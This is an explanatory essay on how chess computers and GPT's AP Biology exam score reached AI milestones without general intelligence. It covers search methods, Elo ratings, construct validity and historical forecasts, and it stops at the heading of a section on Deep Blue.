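# Chess and the AP Biology Exam: Two AI Milestones Reached Without General Intelligence

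## What a milestone is, and how chess strength and the AP Biology exam are scored

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a task chosen in advance that people take as evidence of wider progress once a machine completes it. For decades, one milestone was beating the world chess champion, which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did when it won a match against Garry Kasparov in 1997. A more recent one is a top score on the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates set it as a challenge for the AI company OpenAI in mid-2022. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates recalls that by September the company's GPT model had answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and earned the highest score available. Neither Deep Blue nor GPT had anything close to the full range of human abilities.

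Deep Blue was a narrow system. A narrow system performs a single task, or a small family of tasks, and must be rebuilt to do others, but it can still be far better than any person at what it does. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, calls the champion chess and Go programs "single-domain intelligence". It adds that even where one learning method works for both games, a network trained for Go cannot play chess.

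Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ and some companies prefer an economic one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term became popular around the turn of the century, among researchers who felt that projects such as Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal. Human ability is also a somewhat ambiguous standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that an educated adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster, even though human intelligence as a whole can specialize in chess, medicine or plumbing. So "general" might mean having many skills already or being able to acquire them, and a system could do well by one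 definition and badly by the other.

The system that passed the biology exam was a language model, which is hard to place on this scale. A language model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings) that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They usually then train it further to answer requests. The same model can draft a letter, translate a paragraph and explain cell division, so it is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. Still, Gates wrote in the essay that described the exam result that AGI did not yet exist.

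### From the task to the ability

Both milestones invited the same argument. Let T be the task and G some general ability, such as reasoning or intelligence:

- Whatever does T must have G.
- This system does T.
- So this system has G.

The logic is valid. Whether the system does T is also fairly easy to settle, since a match has a result and an exam has a score, though people can still dispute the conditions. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that T requires G. The evidence for that claim is limited, because before any machine has done T, the only examples are people. Before machines played championship chess, everyone who had played it also had a human's other abilities.

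A person's skill at chess is fairly good evidence of a general capacity to learn. As Chollet (2019) observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, no one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it at a high level must have used such a capacity, and could have used it to learn something else. A machine may have acquired its skill in some other way, in which case the skill is not evidence of that capacity.

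François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, illustrates the slip with a 1973 passage by Allen Newell, a pioneer of psychology and computing. Newell wrote that chess was known to involve search, perception, memory, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet agrees that human players use these abilities but denies that the game requires any of them. A person who has them can apply them to chess, but an engineer who wants only a chess machine can leave them out and look for shortcuts. Chollet describes two ways to obtain skill without generality. Developers can build in their own knowledge of the task, as they did with Deep Blue, or supply so much training data that the system rarely encounters a situation unlike those in the data.

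Few people who name a milestone would defend the word "must" to the last. A more cautious version treats success at T as evidence for G, and the strength of that evidence is then a matter of arithmetic:

odds of G after seeing T = odds of G before × P(T if the system has G) / P(T if it lacks G)

If only one in a hundred systems without general intelligence could do a task, success at the task multiplies the odds that a system has general intelligence by at most 100. If half of them could do it, success at most doubles the odds. Very few people without general intelligence could play championship chess. Nobody knew what share of machines without it could do so when the milestone was set, and that share tends to grow once engineers start working on the particular task.

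Naming a task in advance prevents anyone from picking a flattering one afterward, which gives such predictions some value. But it also tells developers what to aim for, and Chollet objects that developers who know a skill test's task beforehand can use shortcuts to pass it. Gates tried to prevent one such shortcut by asking for a model that could answer questions it had not been specifically trained to answer. That condition makes the exam a better milestone, provided that it was met.

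AI researchers have an informal term, "AI-complete", for problems that they suspect only a generally intelligent machine could solve. If a task were AI-complete, the claim that T requires G would be true of it by definition. But researchers apply the label based on what they believe about a task, and such beliefs have proved unreliable. Machine translation was once a standard candidate, and language models now do it routinely.

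### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. They wanted to measure things that no one can observe directly, such as personality, so they needed a way to tell whether a questionnaire measured what it was supposed to. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the concept to this work in psychology and applies it to tests of language models.

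The last few words of the definition matter most here. An office might give applicants for a bookkeeping job a timed multiplication test. People who are quick and accurate at sums are plausibly also careful, have a feel for numbers and notice when an invoice looks wrong, so the test might be a tolerable way to pick bookkeepers. A pocket calculator would get full marks but could not detect a wrong invoice. The questions and marking would be sound, but the office was relying on a link between sums and other abilities that held among its applicants and does not hold for a calculator.

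Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give this a precise form. Test designers choose questions and interpret scores by studying how a particular population answers. To carry the interpretation over to another group, they need what statisticians call measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the underlying trait, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of answers. Once we know how much of the trait someone has, also knowing their group should not help us predict their answers. The multiplication test badly violates this condition, because a person with no talent for bookkeeping would probably get a middling score, while a calculator with none gets a perfect one.

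Sühr and colleagues conclude that a language model's score on a human exam does not measure the human trait until someone has shown that the test works the same way for models. Some evidence suggests that it often doesn't. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, finds that the same instrument does not measure the same underlying property in people and in models. Much of this work concerns personality and values, though, whereas a biology exam has right answers, and a model that gives them has at least shown that it can answer questions of that kind. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative about what models can do, but they object to inferring a trait such as intelligence from the score.

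Mitchell writes in Scientific American that a machine with a given score on the bar exam may not be able to do what a person with a similar score could do. An employer who reads a candidate's exam results mostly wants to know what else the candidate can do.

### Elo ratings

Chess players have less need of a proxy, because they can find out who is stronger by playing. The usual summary of the results is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, then A's expected score in a game between them is

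1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Take a player rated 2800 against one rated 2400. The difference Rb − Ra is −400, the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over ten games the stronger player should collect about nine points, in some mixture of wins and draws. Equal ratings give 0.5, a gap of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99.

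After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the rating body chooses. If K is 20, the 2800 player in the example gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every player in a club would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the absolute number is a convention, and it has meaning only among players who have met one another or are connected through chains of common opponents. Chess programs, known as engines, mostly play other engines, and enthusiasts rate them on their own lists. The international chess federation, FIDE, rates humans who play humans. The two scales can be compared only if enough games between engines and humans have tied them together. Without such games, the formula's result of 0.99 for an engine rated 3600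 on a computer list against a grandmaster rated 2800 by FIDE is meaningless. Engine ratings also depend on the hardware and thinking time that the testers allow.

A rating doesn't measure how well anyone plays in an absolute sense, either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is merely much better at chess than other humans, who are bad at it. The wording is deliberately provocative, but it shows that "world-champion level" is a rank among people, at a game that people find hard.

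### The AP Biology exam

The College Board, an American organization, runs the AP program, which offers high-school students college-level courses in 40 subjects, each ending in an exam. Students who do well can earn college credit or skip introductory classes. According to the College Board's *AP Biology Course and Exam Description*, which took effect in fall 2025, the biology course is equivalent to a two-semester introductory course for college biology majors, and students should already have taken high-school biology and chemistry.

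The exam lasts three hours and has two halves of equal weight:

| Part | Questions | Time | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 60 | 90 minutes | 50% |
| Free response | 2 long (9 points each) and 4 short (4 points each) | 90 minutes | 50% |

A machine marks the multiple-choice answers. College faculty and experienced AP teachers mark the written ones.

The College Board intends the exam to test more than recall, and Gates chose it for that reason. The course description sets out six "science practices": explaining concepts, interpreting diagrams and models, working out questions and methods, describing data, doing statistical analysis, and arguing from evidence. Explaining concepts accounts for 25–33% of the multiple-choice section and arguing from evidence for 20–26%. One sample question describes a lake that researchers divided with a waterproof curtain. They added sucrose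 to one side, and sucrose and phosphate to the other, then tracked phytoplankton growth for more than a decade. Students have to decide from a graph which nutrient had been limiting growth, and then which further treatment would have made the best control. One of the long written questions requires them to construct a graph. Knowing a lot of biology may not be enough to answer such questions, and a student who reasons well about experiments could get some of them right with fairly little.

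The two halves combine into a score from 1 to 5. The College Board describes a 5 as "extremely well qualified" and equates it with an A in the corresponding college course. Unlike an Elo rating, the score does not depend on how other candidates did, so everyone who earns the required number of points gets a 5. The College Board sets the point thresholds by looking at how many points successful college students earn on AP questions, how many points faculty expect at each level, and what performance predicts an AP student's success in a later course.

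That last criterion relies on what high-scoring students tend to have in common, including things the exam doesn't test. For instance, the course requires a quarter of teaching time to be spent on hands-on laboratory work, so a student with a 5 has usually handled equipment and seen an experiment go wrong. A college can reasonably take this experience into account, but a language model can earn the same 5 from text alone.

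Because there is no curve, the share of top scores varies from year to year. In May 2025, 54,306 of the 288,132 students who took the exam (18.8%) got a 5, according to the College Board's *AP Biology Student Score Distributions* (2025). The College Board's *2026 AP Score Distributions* (2026) reports that 15% got a 5 and 71% got a 3 or higher. The College Board's *2022 AP Score Distributions* (2022) shows that 15.0% also got a 5 in the year of the GPT demonstration, so the model's score matched those of roughly the top one in seven students who had chosen to take a college-level exam.

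## 1950 to 1979: why chess was expected to need general intelligence

Chess had a reputation as a test of the mind long before computers could play it. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built a robed mannequin that seemed to play by machinery. Over 84 years of exhibitions it beat Napoleon Bonaparte and Benjamin Franklin, though a person hidden inside chose the moves. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) explains that the machine fascinated people because they regarded chess as the summit of human reasoning, so a machine that could play it seemed to threaten the idea that only humans could reason.

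As early as 1946, the British mathematician Alan Turing used chess as an example of what a thinking machine might do. In 1950 he proposed judging machines by their answers to typed questions, and his sample questions included a chess endgame, a sum and a request for a sonnet. He also wrote rules for choosing chess moves. No computer could run them yet, so he worked through them on paper, taking more than half an hour per move. According to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, he beat a beginner this way and lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie.

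Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had recently founded information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he gave four reasons for starting with this game. The first three were that its rules and goal are sharply defined, that the problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and that the discrete board and moves suit a digital computer. The fourth was that people generally think playing chess well requires thinking. A good chess machine would therefore force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking", though Shannon did not say which he would choose.

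Shannon also hoped that chess would be a "wedge" for more important problems, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls and making logical deductions. The methods programmers learned from chess would help them build other machines. This could be true even if the chess machine could do nothing but play chess.

Allen Newell, the programmer Cliff Shaw and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made a bolder claim in their 1958 paper *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (reprinted as Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988). They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger quotes the line from a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but it first appeared in the 1958 paper.) They were treating success at chess as evidence about the mind, which is plausible only if a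 machine has to play chess in something like the way people do.

### The fruit fly of AI

Researchers soon had a shorter justification for working on chess, calling it the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that Thomas Hunt Morgan and other geneticists bred to study heredity. The comparison came from Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, who had to defend spending expensive computer time on chess. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965 and its first appearance in print to 1973. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who did much to spread the comparison, recalls in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) that Kronrod probably made it in 1966, during a year-long telegraph match between programs from Stanford University and the Moscow institute.

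McCarthy explained the analogy in a 1982 draft, *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence*. Better elephants would be more useful than better fruit flies, but geneticists study flies because a thousand fit in a bottle and breed a new generation in a week. Chess was similarly convenient because programs were fairly easy to compare with people and many problem positions had known answers. McCarthy also thought it an advantage that chess involves "only some of the intellectual mechanisms required for general intelligence", since AI had proved difficult and it helped to study the mechanisms separately.

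The best-known defender of the comparison expected chess to teach researchers about some parts of intelligence, provided they used it for that purpose. He did not think a chess champion would have to be generally intelligent. Others expected chess research to achieve more. A statement quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* likens it to Morgan's fly-breeding, which led decades later to genetic engineering.

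McCarthy complained in 1982 that most people who wrote chess programs had sporting or commercial motives, often published nothing, and cared more about winning tournaments than about understanding why their programs won. Sponsors were nervous too, and one asked a student not to acknowledge its support for a thesis that used chess to study pattern matching. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced hundreds of papers and thousands of programs but little fundamental theory.

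### Why a computer cannot search the whole game

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with perfect play. A machine could in principle find out which by following every possible line to the end of the game and working backward.

Shannon showed that checking every possible game is hopeless. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can go about 30 × 30 = 900 ways, or roughly 10^3. A game of 40 moves on each side can then go about (10^3)^40 = 10^120 ways. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one of these every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. The division actually gives about 10^106 years.

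A machine could instead look up the right move in a dictionary of positions. Different sequences of moves often reach the same position, so there are far fewer positions than games, but Shannon still estimated about 10^43 positions.

A practical program therefore has to stop somewhere and estimate who is ahead. It does this with an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a score without playing the game out. Shannon's illustration takes the difference between White's count and Black's for each of several features, multiplies it by a weight w, and adds up the results:

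f = Σ w × (White's count − Black's count)

| Feature | Weight w |
|---|---|
| Legal move available | 0.1 |
| Pawn weakness (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Knight or bishop | 3 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Queen | 9 |
| King | 200 |

Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more isolated pawn than Black, and four more legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, so White is ahead by a little less than two pawns. The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else.

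The weights 0.5 and 0.1 were Shannon's rough guesses, and he expected any such principle to have exceptions. The formula reduces much human chess advice to arithmetic that a computer can do quickly.

### Minimax search

The program then uses minimax search to turn scores into a move, on the assumption that White will try to maximize the score and Black will try to minimize it. For each of White's moves, the program finds the reply that is worst for White, then picks the move with the highest worst-case score.

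Shannon's example has three possible moves for White and three replies to each, with worst cases of +1, −7 and −6. The nine individual scores below are invented to give the same results:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +4 | +8 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +9 | −6 |

White should play A. Move C could lead to +9, the highest score in the table, but only if Black blundered. To look further ahead, the program builds a larger tree, scores the positions at the far end, and works back to the current position, taking the minimum score at Black's turns and the maximum at White's.

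The scores can be misleading if the program stops searching in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen, White appears to be nine points ahead, even if Black is about to take White's queen in return. More generally, a serious loss one move beyond the point where the search stops has no effect on the program's choice, a problem programmers call the horizon effect.

### Shannon's two types of program

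Shannon called a program type A if it examined every legal line to the same fixed depth, an approach also known as full-width search. He expected such a program to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about 10^9 positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at one position per microsecond. Three moves is also shallow compared with the 15 or 20 that a world champion could sometimes calculate along a single line.

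A type B program differs from type A in two ways. First, it follows a line until the position has settled, with no captures or checks pending. Shannon suggested always looking at least two moves ahead and never more than ten. Second, the program selects which moves to examine. Checks, captures and attacking moves get priority, most other moves get little attention, and the selection becomes stricter as the line gets longer. Both types use minimax to compare the positions they reach.

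Examining only selected moves can save a chess program a great deal of work. Alex Bernstein's program at IBM, one of the first to play complete games, considered only seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. That makes 7^4 = 2,401 final positions. With 30 moves at each turn, there would have been 810,000. But if the best move ranked eighth, the program would never consider it. Shannon had warned against discarding moves that merely look bad, since giving up a piece is sometimes very strong.

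People seemed to play more like type B. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In the example Shannon reproduced, the master looked at 16 variations and just 44 positions.

The selectivity of strong players was probably the best evidence that chess needed intelligence. They couldn't check everything and played well while checking almost nothing, so their skill had to lie in knowing where to look. It was natural to suppose that a machine would need the same skill, which looks a lot like judgment. But a machine might also play well by examining a million positions, far more than 44 and far fewer than 10^120, using much more calculation to make up for much worse judgment than a master's.

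Shannon partly anticipated this. Ensmenger describes him as favoring type B because it was closer to human thinking, and Shannon did consider it much better. But he also wrote that he was not suggesting "we should design the strategy in our own image". Computers were fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, so he thought they should rely more on calculation than people do.

### Alpha-beta pruning

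Alpha-beta pruning lets a full-width program skip many positions that cannot affect its choice and still find exactly the same move. Shannon's estimate of 10^9 positions assumed that the program had to score every one. Newell, Shaw and Simon used the technique in their 1958 program, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno with inventing it independently.

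Suppose a program works through the table above row by row, from left to right. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White +1. It then scores the first reply to B and gets −7. White can now do no better than −7 with B, so the program skips the other two replies, because their scores can't make B better than A. The first reply to C scores +2, so C might still be better than A. The second scores −6, which rules C out, and the program stops after scoring six positions instead of nine.

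Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, here +1. In deeper trees the program also tracks beta, the score Black can already hold White to. If a position turns out to be better for White than beta, Black will avoid it, so the program can stop examining it.

How many positions this skips depends on the order in which the program checks moves. It would have scored only five positions if it had checked the −6 reply to C first, but all nine if it had checked B, then C, then A, with Black's best reply last each time.

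The general formula follows from what the program has to prove. Let b be the number of moves in each position and d the number of plies, with d even. Plain minimax scores b^d positions. With perfect ordering, the program needs to establish two things:

- White can get at least the final value. This takes one move at each of White's turns and every reply at each of Black's, which leads to b^(d/2) final positions.
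- Black can hold White to that value. This takes every move at White's turns and one reply at each of Black's, which again leads to b^(d/2) positions.

One position belongs to both sets, so the total is 2b^(d/2) − 1. In the table, b is 3 and d is 2, so the total is 5.

For Shannon's three moves on each side, b is 30 and d is 6. Plain minimax scores 30^6, or 729 million positions, which Shannon rounded up to 10^9. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta scores 53,999. At one position per microsecond, that cuts the search from 12 minutes to about a twentieth of a second. A program can instead use the saved time to look up to twice as far ahead.

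No program can order moves perfectly, because it would need to know the best moves before searching for them. Simple rules, such as trying captures first, still get a fair part of the benefit. A mistake in ordering only slows the search, whereas one in type B selection can lose the game.

### When a machine would win

The most famous forecast came from a banquet speech Simon gave in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) presented it as joint work, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the predictions. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics found valuable, and most theories in psychology would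 take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

Simon and Newell extrapolated their ten-year forecast from the speed of recent work. With Shaw, they had written a program that discovered proofs of theorems. Another program played what Simon called a pretty fair game of checkers, several could play rudimentary chess, and a computer in Illinois was composing music in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. Nobody had much idea how quickly the next steps would get harder.

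The chess forecast was about 30 years too early, since Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, because the date was the easiest part of the chess forecast to check.

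The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He argued that early successes had persuaded researchers that all intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so that more of the same work would eventually cover them all. Progress had since run into greater difficulties. Chess was one of his examples. A June 1966 magazine article, described in *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, repeated his point that no computer could yet play a decent game and mentioned that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program.

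In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* preserves the moves. AI researchers greatly enjoyed his defeat, which showed that programs were improving. But Dreyfus had been much closer on timing than Simon and Newell, whose ten-year prediction expired that November, when Mac Hack was playing at about the level of an ordinary club player.

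The argument became personal. Seymour Papert, also of MIT, wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter, headed "Liars?", discusses whether Simon had hidden the difficulties or implied that the prediction had almost come true.

In 1968, after the Scottish chess player David Levy beat McCarthy in a casual game at a conference in Edinburgh, McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that none would, and other researchers later joined McCarthy's side. Levy was a strong player, soon to be an international master, but far below the world champion. So even the optimists were now predicting something easier than Simon and Newell had a decade earlier, and still allowing ten years for it.

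### What kind of machine would win

A forecaster could be right about what kind of machine would become chess champion and badly wrong about when, or the reverse. Simon and Newell expected the champion to use heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing the best answer. They saw heuristics as a general method, and their theory of heuristic problem solving was meant to explain how people handle vague, poorly structured problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, and to let computers do the same. They put chess, theorems and music on one list because they expected the same kind of progress to deliver all of them. Simon said the range of problems that machines could handle would grow until it matched the range of the human mind.

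Dreyfus thought the method was wrong because people rely on forms of information processing that digital programs leave out. One is a vague awareness of the whole situation, which draws a chess player's attention to a promising part of the board before any calculation starts. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds, believed that only two could be programmed, and placed chess in one of the other two. According to the abstract of his report, significant progress on those two would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

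De Groot's experiment supports Dreyfus's description of human players, who clearly do not choose moves by counting through millions of positions. But to reach his conclusion about machines, Dreyfus also had to assume that only the human method would work, and evidence of how people play cannot establish that.

Levy had a view about method, though his bet did not depend on one. In 1976 he pointed to a lack of conceptual progress over two decades and guessed that no program would become an international master before the end of the century. He was assuming that programs needed new concepts.

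In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter offered a "speculation" that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs that can beat anyone may exist, he wrote in a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. If asked to play chess, one of them might reply that it was bored with the game and would rather talk about poetry.

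Hofstadter gave no date, so the passage forecasts only the method. The computer scientist Ernest Davis connects the prediction to the book's main theme, the ability to step outside a system and reason about it from a higher level. If beating the best players requires that ability, a program that has it could presumably step outside chess and find something else to do. Davis remembers finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he allows that this might be hindsight. Hofstadter later changed his mind.

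Simon and Newell were optimists and Dreyfus was a skeptic, but they and Hofstadter all expected championship chess to depend on the abilities people use to play it. They disagreed about whether and when computers would have those abilities. If a machine could win without them, its victory would do very little to settle which of these views of the mind was right.

### Full-width search takes the lead

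The telegraph match between Moscow and Stanford was an early hint that full-width search might work better than selective search. The Moscow program, which searched full-width, beat Stanford's selective program 3–1. One match between two programs is weak evidence, and most programmers continued to prefer the selective approach, known as type B.

In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University in Illinois switched to full-width search with alpha-beta pruning for Chess 4.0. They had been winning the American computer chess championships with a selective (type B) program, and they went on winning after the switch. Programmers then almost completely abandoned type B, according to Ensmenger. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* also dates the change to the 1970s and attributes it to faster computers and more efficient search.

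Choosing which moves to search had turned out to be harder than it looked. A master can ignore almost every legal move because he or she rarely misjudges which ones matter. A program with cruder rules will sooner or later discard the move it needs, and a single oversight can lose a game. Full-width search avoids this problem within its depth limit, and alpha-beta reduced the computation enough to make it practical.

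Relying on search also meant that programmers could benefit from better computers without learning anything new about chess. Ensmenger says that performance scaled linearly with hardware. This is true of the number of positions a program can examine, but search depth grows more slowly. With well-ordered alpha-beta, each extra ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 30, so a program needs a computer roughly five or six times as fast to see one ply further. Computers were improving quickly enough to make this worthwhile. The method was also simple and robust. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program, Microchess, into about a thousand bytes of memory.

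Full-width programs kept part of Type B. They retained Shannon's first improvement, following captures until a position was quiet before scoring it. But they dropped the selection of moves near the start of each line, which was the part that was supposed to resemble human judgment.

Some researchers thought that this approach would reach a limit. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, included an endgame in his 1974 doctoral thesis that illustrates why. As McCarthy explains it, a person sees that Black's king has to stay near one of White's pawns to stop it from becoming a queen. White's king can therefore go around the other pawns and win one of them in at most ten moves. The player need not work out exactly where Black's king will go. A program looking five plies ahead would not find this plan and would just move its king toward the center. Berliner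 wrote that most problems in chess are immediate tactical ones, which obscured the programs' lack of "global ideas".

McCarthy gave this position to several programs at the 1989 world computer championship. They all solved it in 3 to 20 seconds, by brute force and by storing the results of positions they had already examined. Storing results helps here because only the kings and one pawn can move, so the same arrangements keep coming up. McCarthy still believed that people solved it by a much simpler process, which the programs did not use, and he was surely right.

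By the late 1970s the best programs played as well as strong amateurs. Levy settled his bet in Toronto in 1978 with a match against Chess 4.7, a descendant of Slate and Atkin's 1973 program. He won 3½–1½, but he lost one game, the first an international master had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The program could only play chess. Hofstadter published his speculation the following year.

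Chess 4.7 had a rating of about 2000, which is roughly comparable to human ratings because versions of the program had played in human tournaments. The world champion, Anatoly Karpov, was rated about 2700. With a 700-point gap, the Elo formula gives the program an expected score of fewer than two points in 100 games against Karpov.

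## 1980 to 1997: how search and special hardware beat the world champion

By 1980 most chess programmers had settled on full-width search, but they didn't know how strong it could make their programs. Each extra ply multiplied the work by five or six, so a lot depended on how much strength it added. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, a creator of the Unix operating system, could test this with Belle, a computer he and his colleague Joe Condon had built with special circuits for generating moves, scoring positions and storing results. The Chessprogramming wiki describes its method as pure brute force. Belle won the world computer championship in 1980. In its final form it examined about 160,000 positions a second and could look eight plies ahead.

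### What an extra ply is worth

Thompson made Belle play against itself. The two sides were identical except that one searched a ply deeper, so only depth or luck could explain a difference in their results. Searching four plies, Belle scored 16 points out of 20 against the version that searched three. Five plies scored 14½ out of 20 against four. Running the Elo formula backward turns such scores into rating gaps, where s is the stronger side's share of the points:

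rating gap = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

The two results come to about 240 and 170 points. Heinz reports in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000) that the average gain across the whole experiment, from three to eight plies, was 246 points per ply. In a second experiment, every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other. The average gain was 217 points, and the gains seemed to shrink slightly from six plies onward. If these gains had carried over to games against people, about three more plies would have closed the 700-point gap between the best program of 1978 and the world champion.

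Twenty games is a small sample, though. Heinz estimates the standard error of a score as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of points won and n is the number of games. For 14½ out of 20, that is about 0.10, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.92, and the rating gap from 20 to 430 points. Thompson's results were therefore too uncertain to show whether the gains were shrinking. Several teams repeated the experiment with their own programs and found gains of around 200 points per ply, but they also played too few games.

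Heinz therefore had Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, play 14,650 games against versions of itself that searched one ply less. Some of the results:

| Depths compared | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 plies v. 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 8 plies v. 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 10 plies v. 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 12 plies v. 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

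Returns diminished, at least for this program. As depth increased, the deeper-searching side won less often and drew more, while its losses stayed about the same. A twelfth ply was still worth roughly half as much as a sixth. These gains came against a nearly identical opponent, and they may not carry over to games against people, who make different mistakes from a program that sees one ply less.

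At a 1984 conference, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In the museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, remembers people graphing computer ratings and predicting that progress would tail off at about 2200. When programs passed 2200, people raised the predicted limit to 2400, and then to 2500. Thompson was more optimistic. He estimated, using what he later called a fake-y back-of-the-envelope calculation, that a program that searched 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

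### HiTech, ChipTest and Deep Thought

The next strong machines came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Hans Berliner, who had complained in his thesis that programs lacked global ideas, led the team that built HiTech, which included Carl Ebeling. HiTech used one processor for each square of the board. Campbell, then Berliner's doctoral student, says it was the first program rated above 2400 by the US Chess Federation. It also won a match against Arnold Denker, who held chess's highest title, grandmaster, but was well past his prime.

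Meanwhile a graduate student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had put a whole move generator on a single chip. He and fellow students, including Campbell, borrowed a workstation, gathered other parts from around the department and built ChipTest, which searched about 500,000 positions a second but had only a very simple evaluation function. Its successor, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 a second and had a better evaluation function. In 1988 Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen, a far stronger player than Denker, and became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament game.

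In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu recalls wanting to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster (Hsu, 1999). In theory, a thousandfold speedup adds about four plies, because 5.5 to the fourth power is a little over 900. Added to Belle's eight, that makes 12, the depth Thompson had given in his rough estimate for reaching world championship level.

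Kasparov easily won both games of a short match against Deep Thought in 1989. IBM hired part of the team anyway, for a project that took seven years. Campbell thinks the company wanted good researchers, work on parallel computing, and the prestige that success would bring.

The team's interim machine, Deep Thought 2, beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993, but its circuits could not recognize "bishops of opposite color", where each player has one bishop and the two move on different-colored squares. Chess players know that such endgames are often drawn, even when one side has an extra pawn. Its developers had to add this knowledge in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors where software and hardware met. More calculation at the usual depths did not make up for the missing knowledge, because the draw might be 50 moves away.

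### Inside Deep Blue

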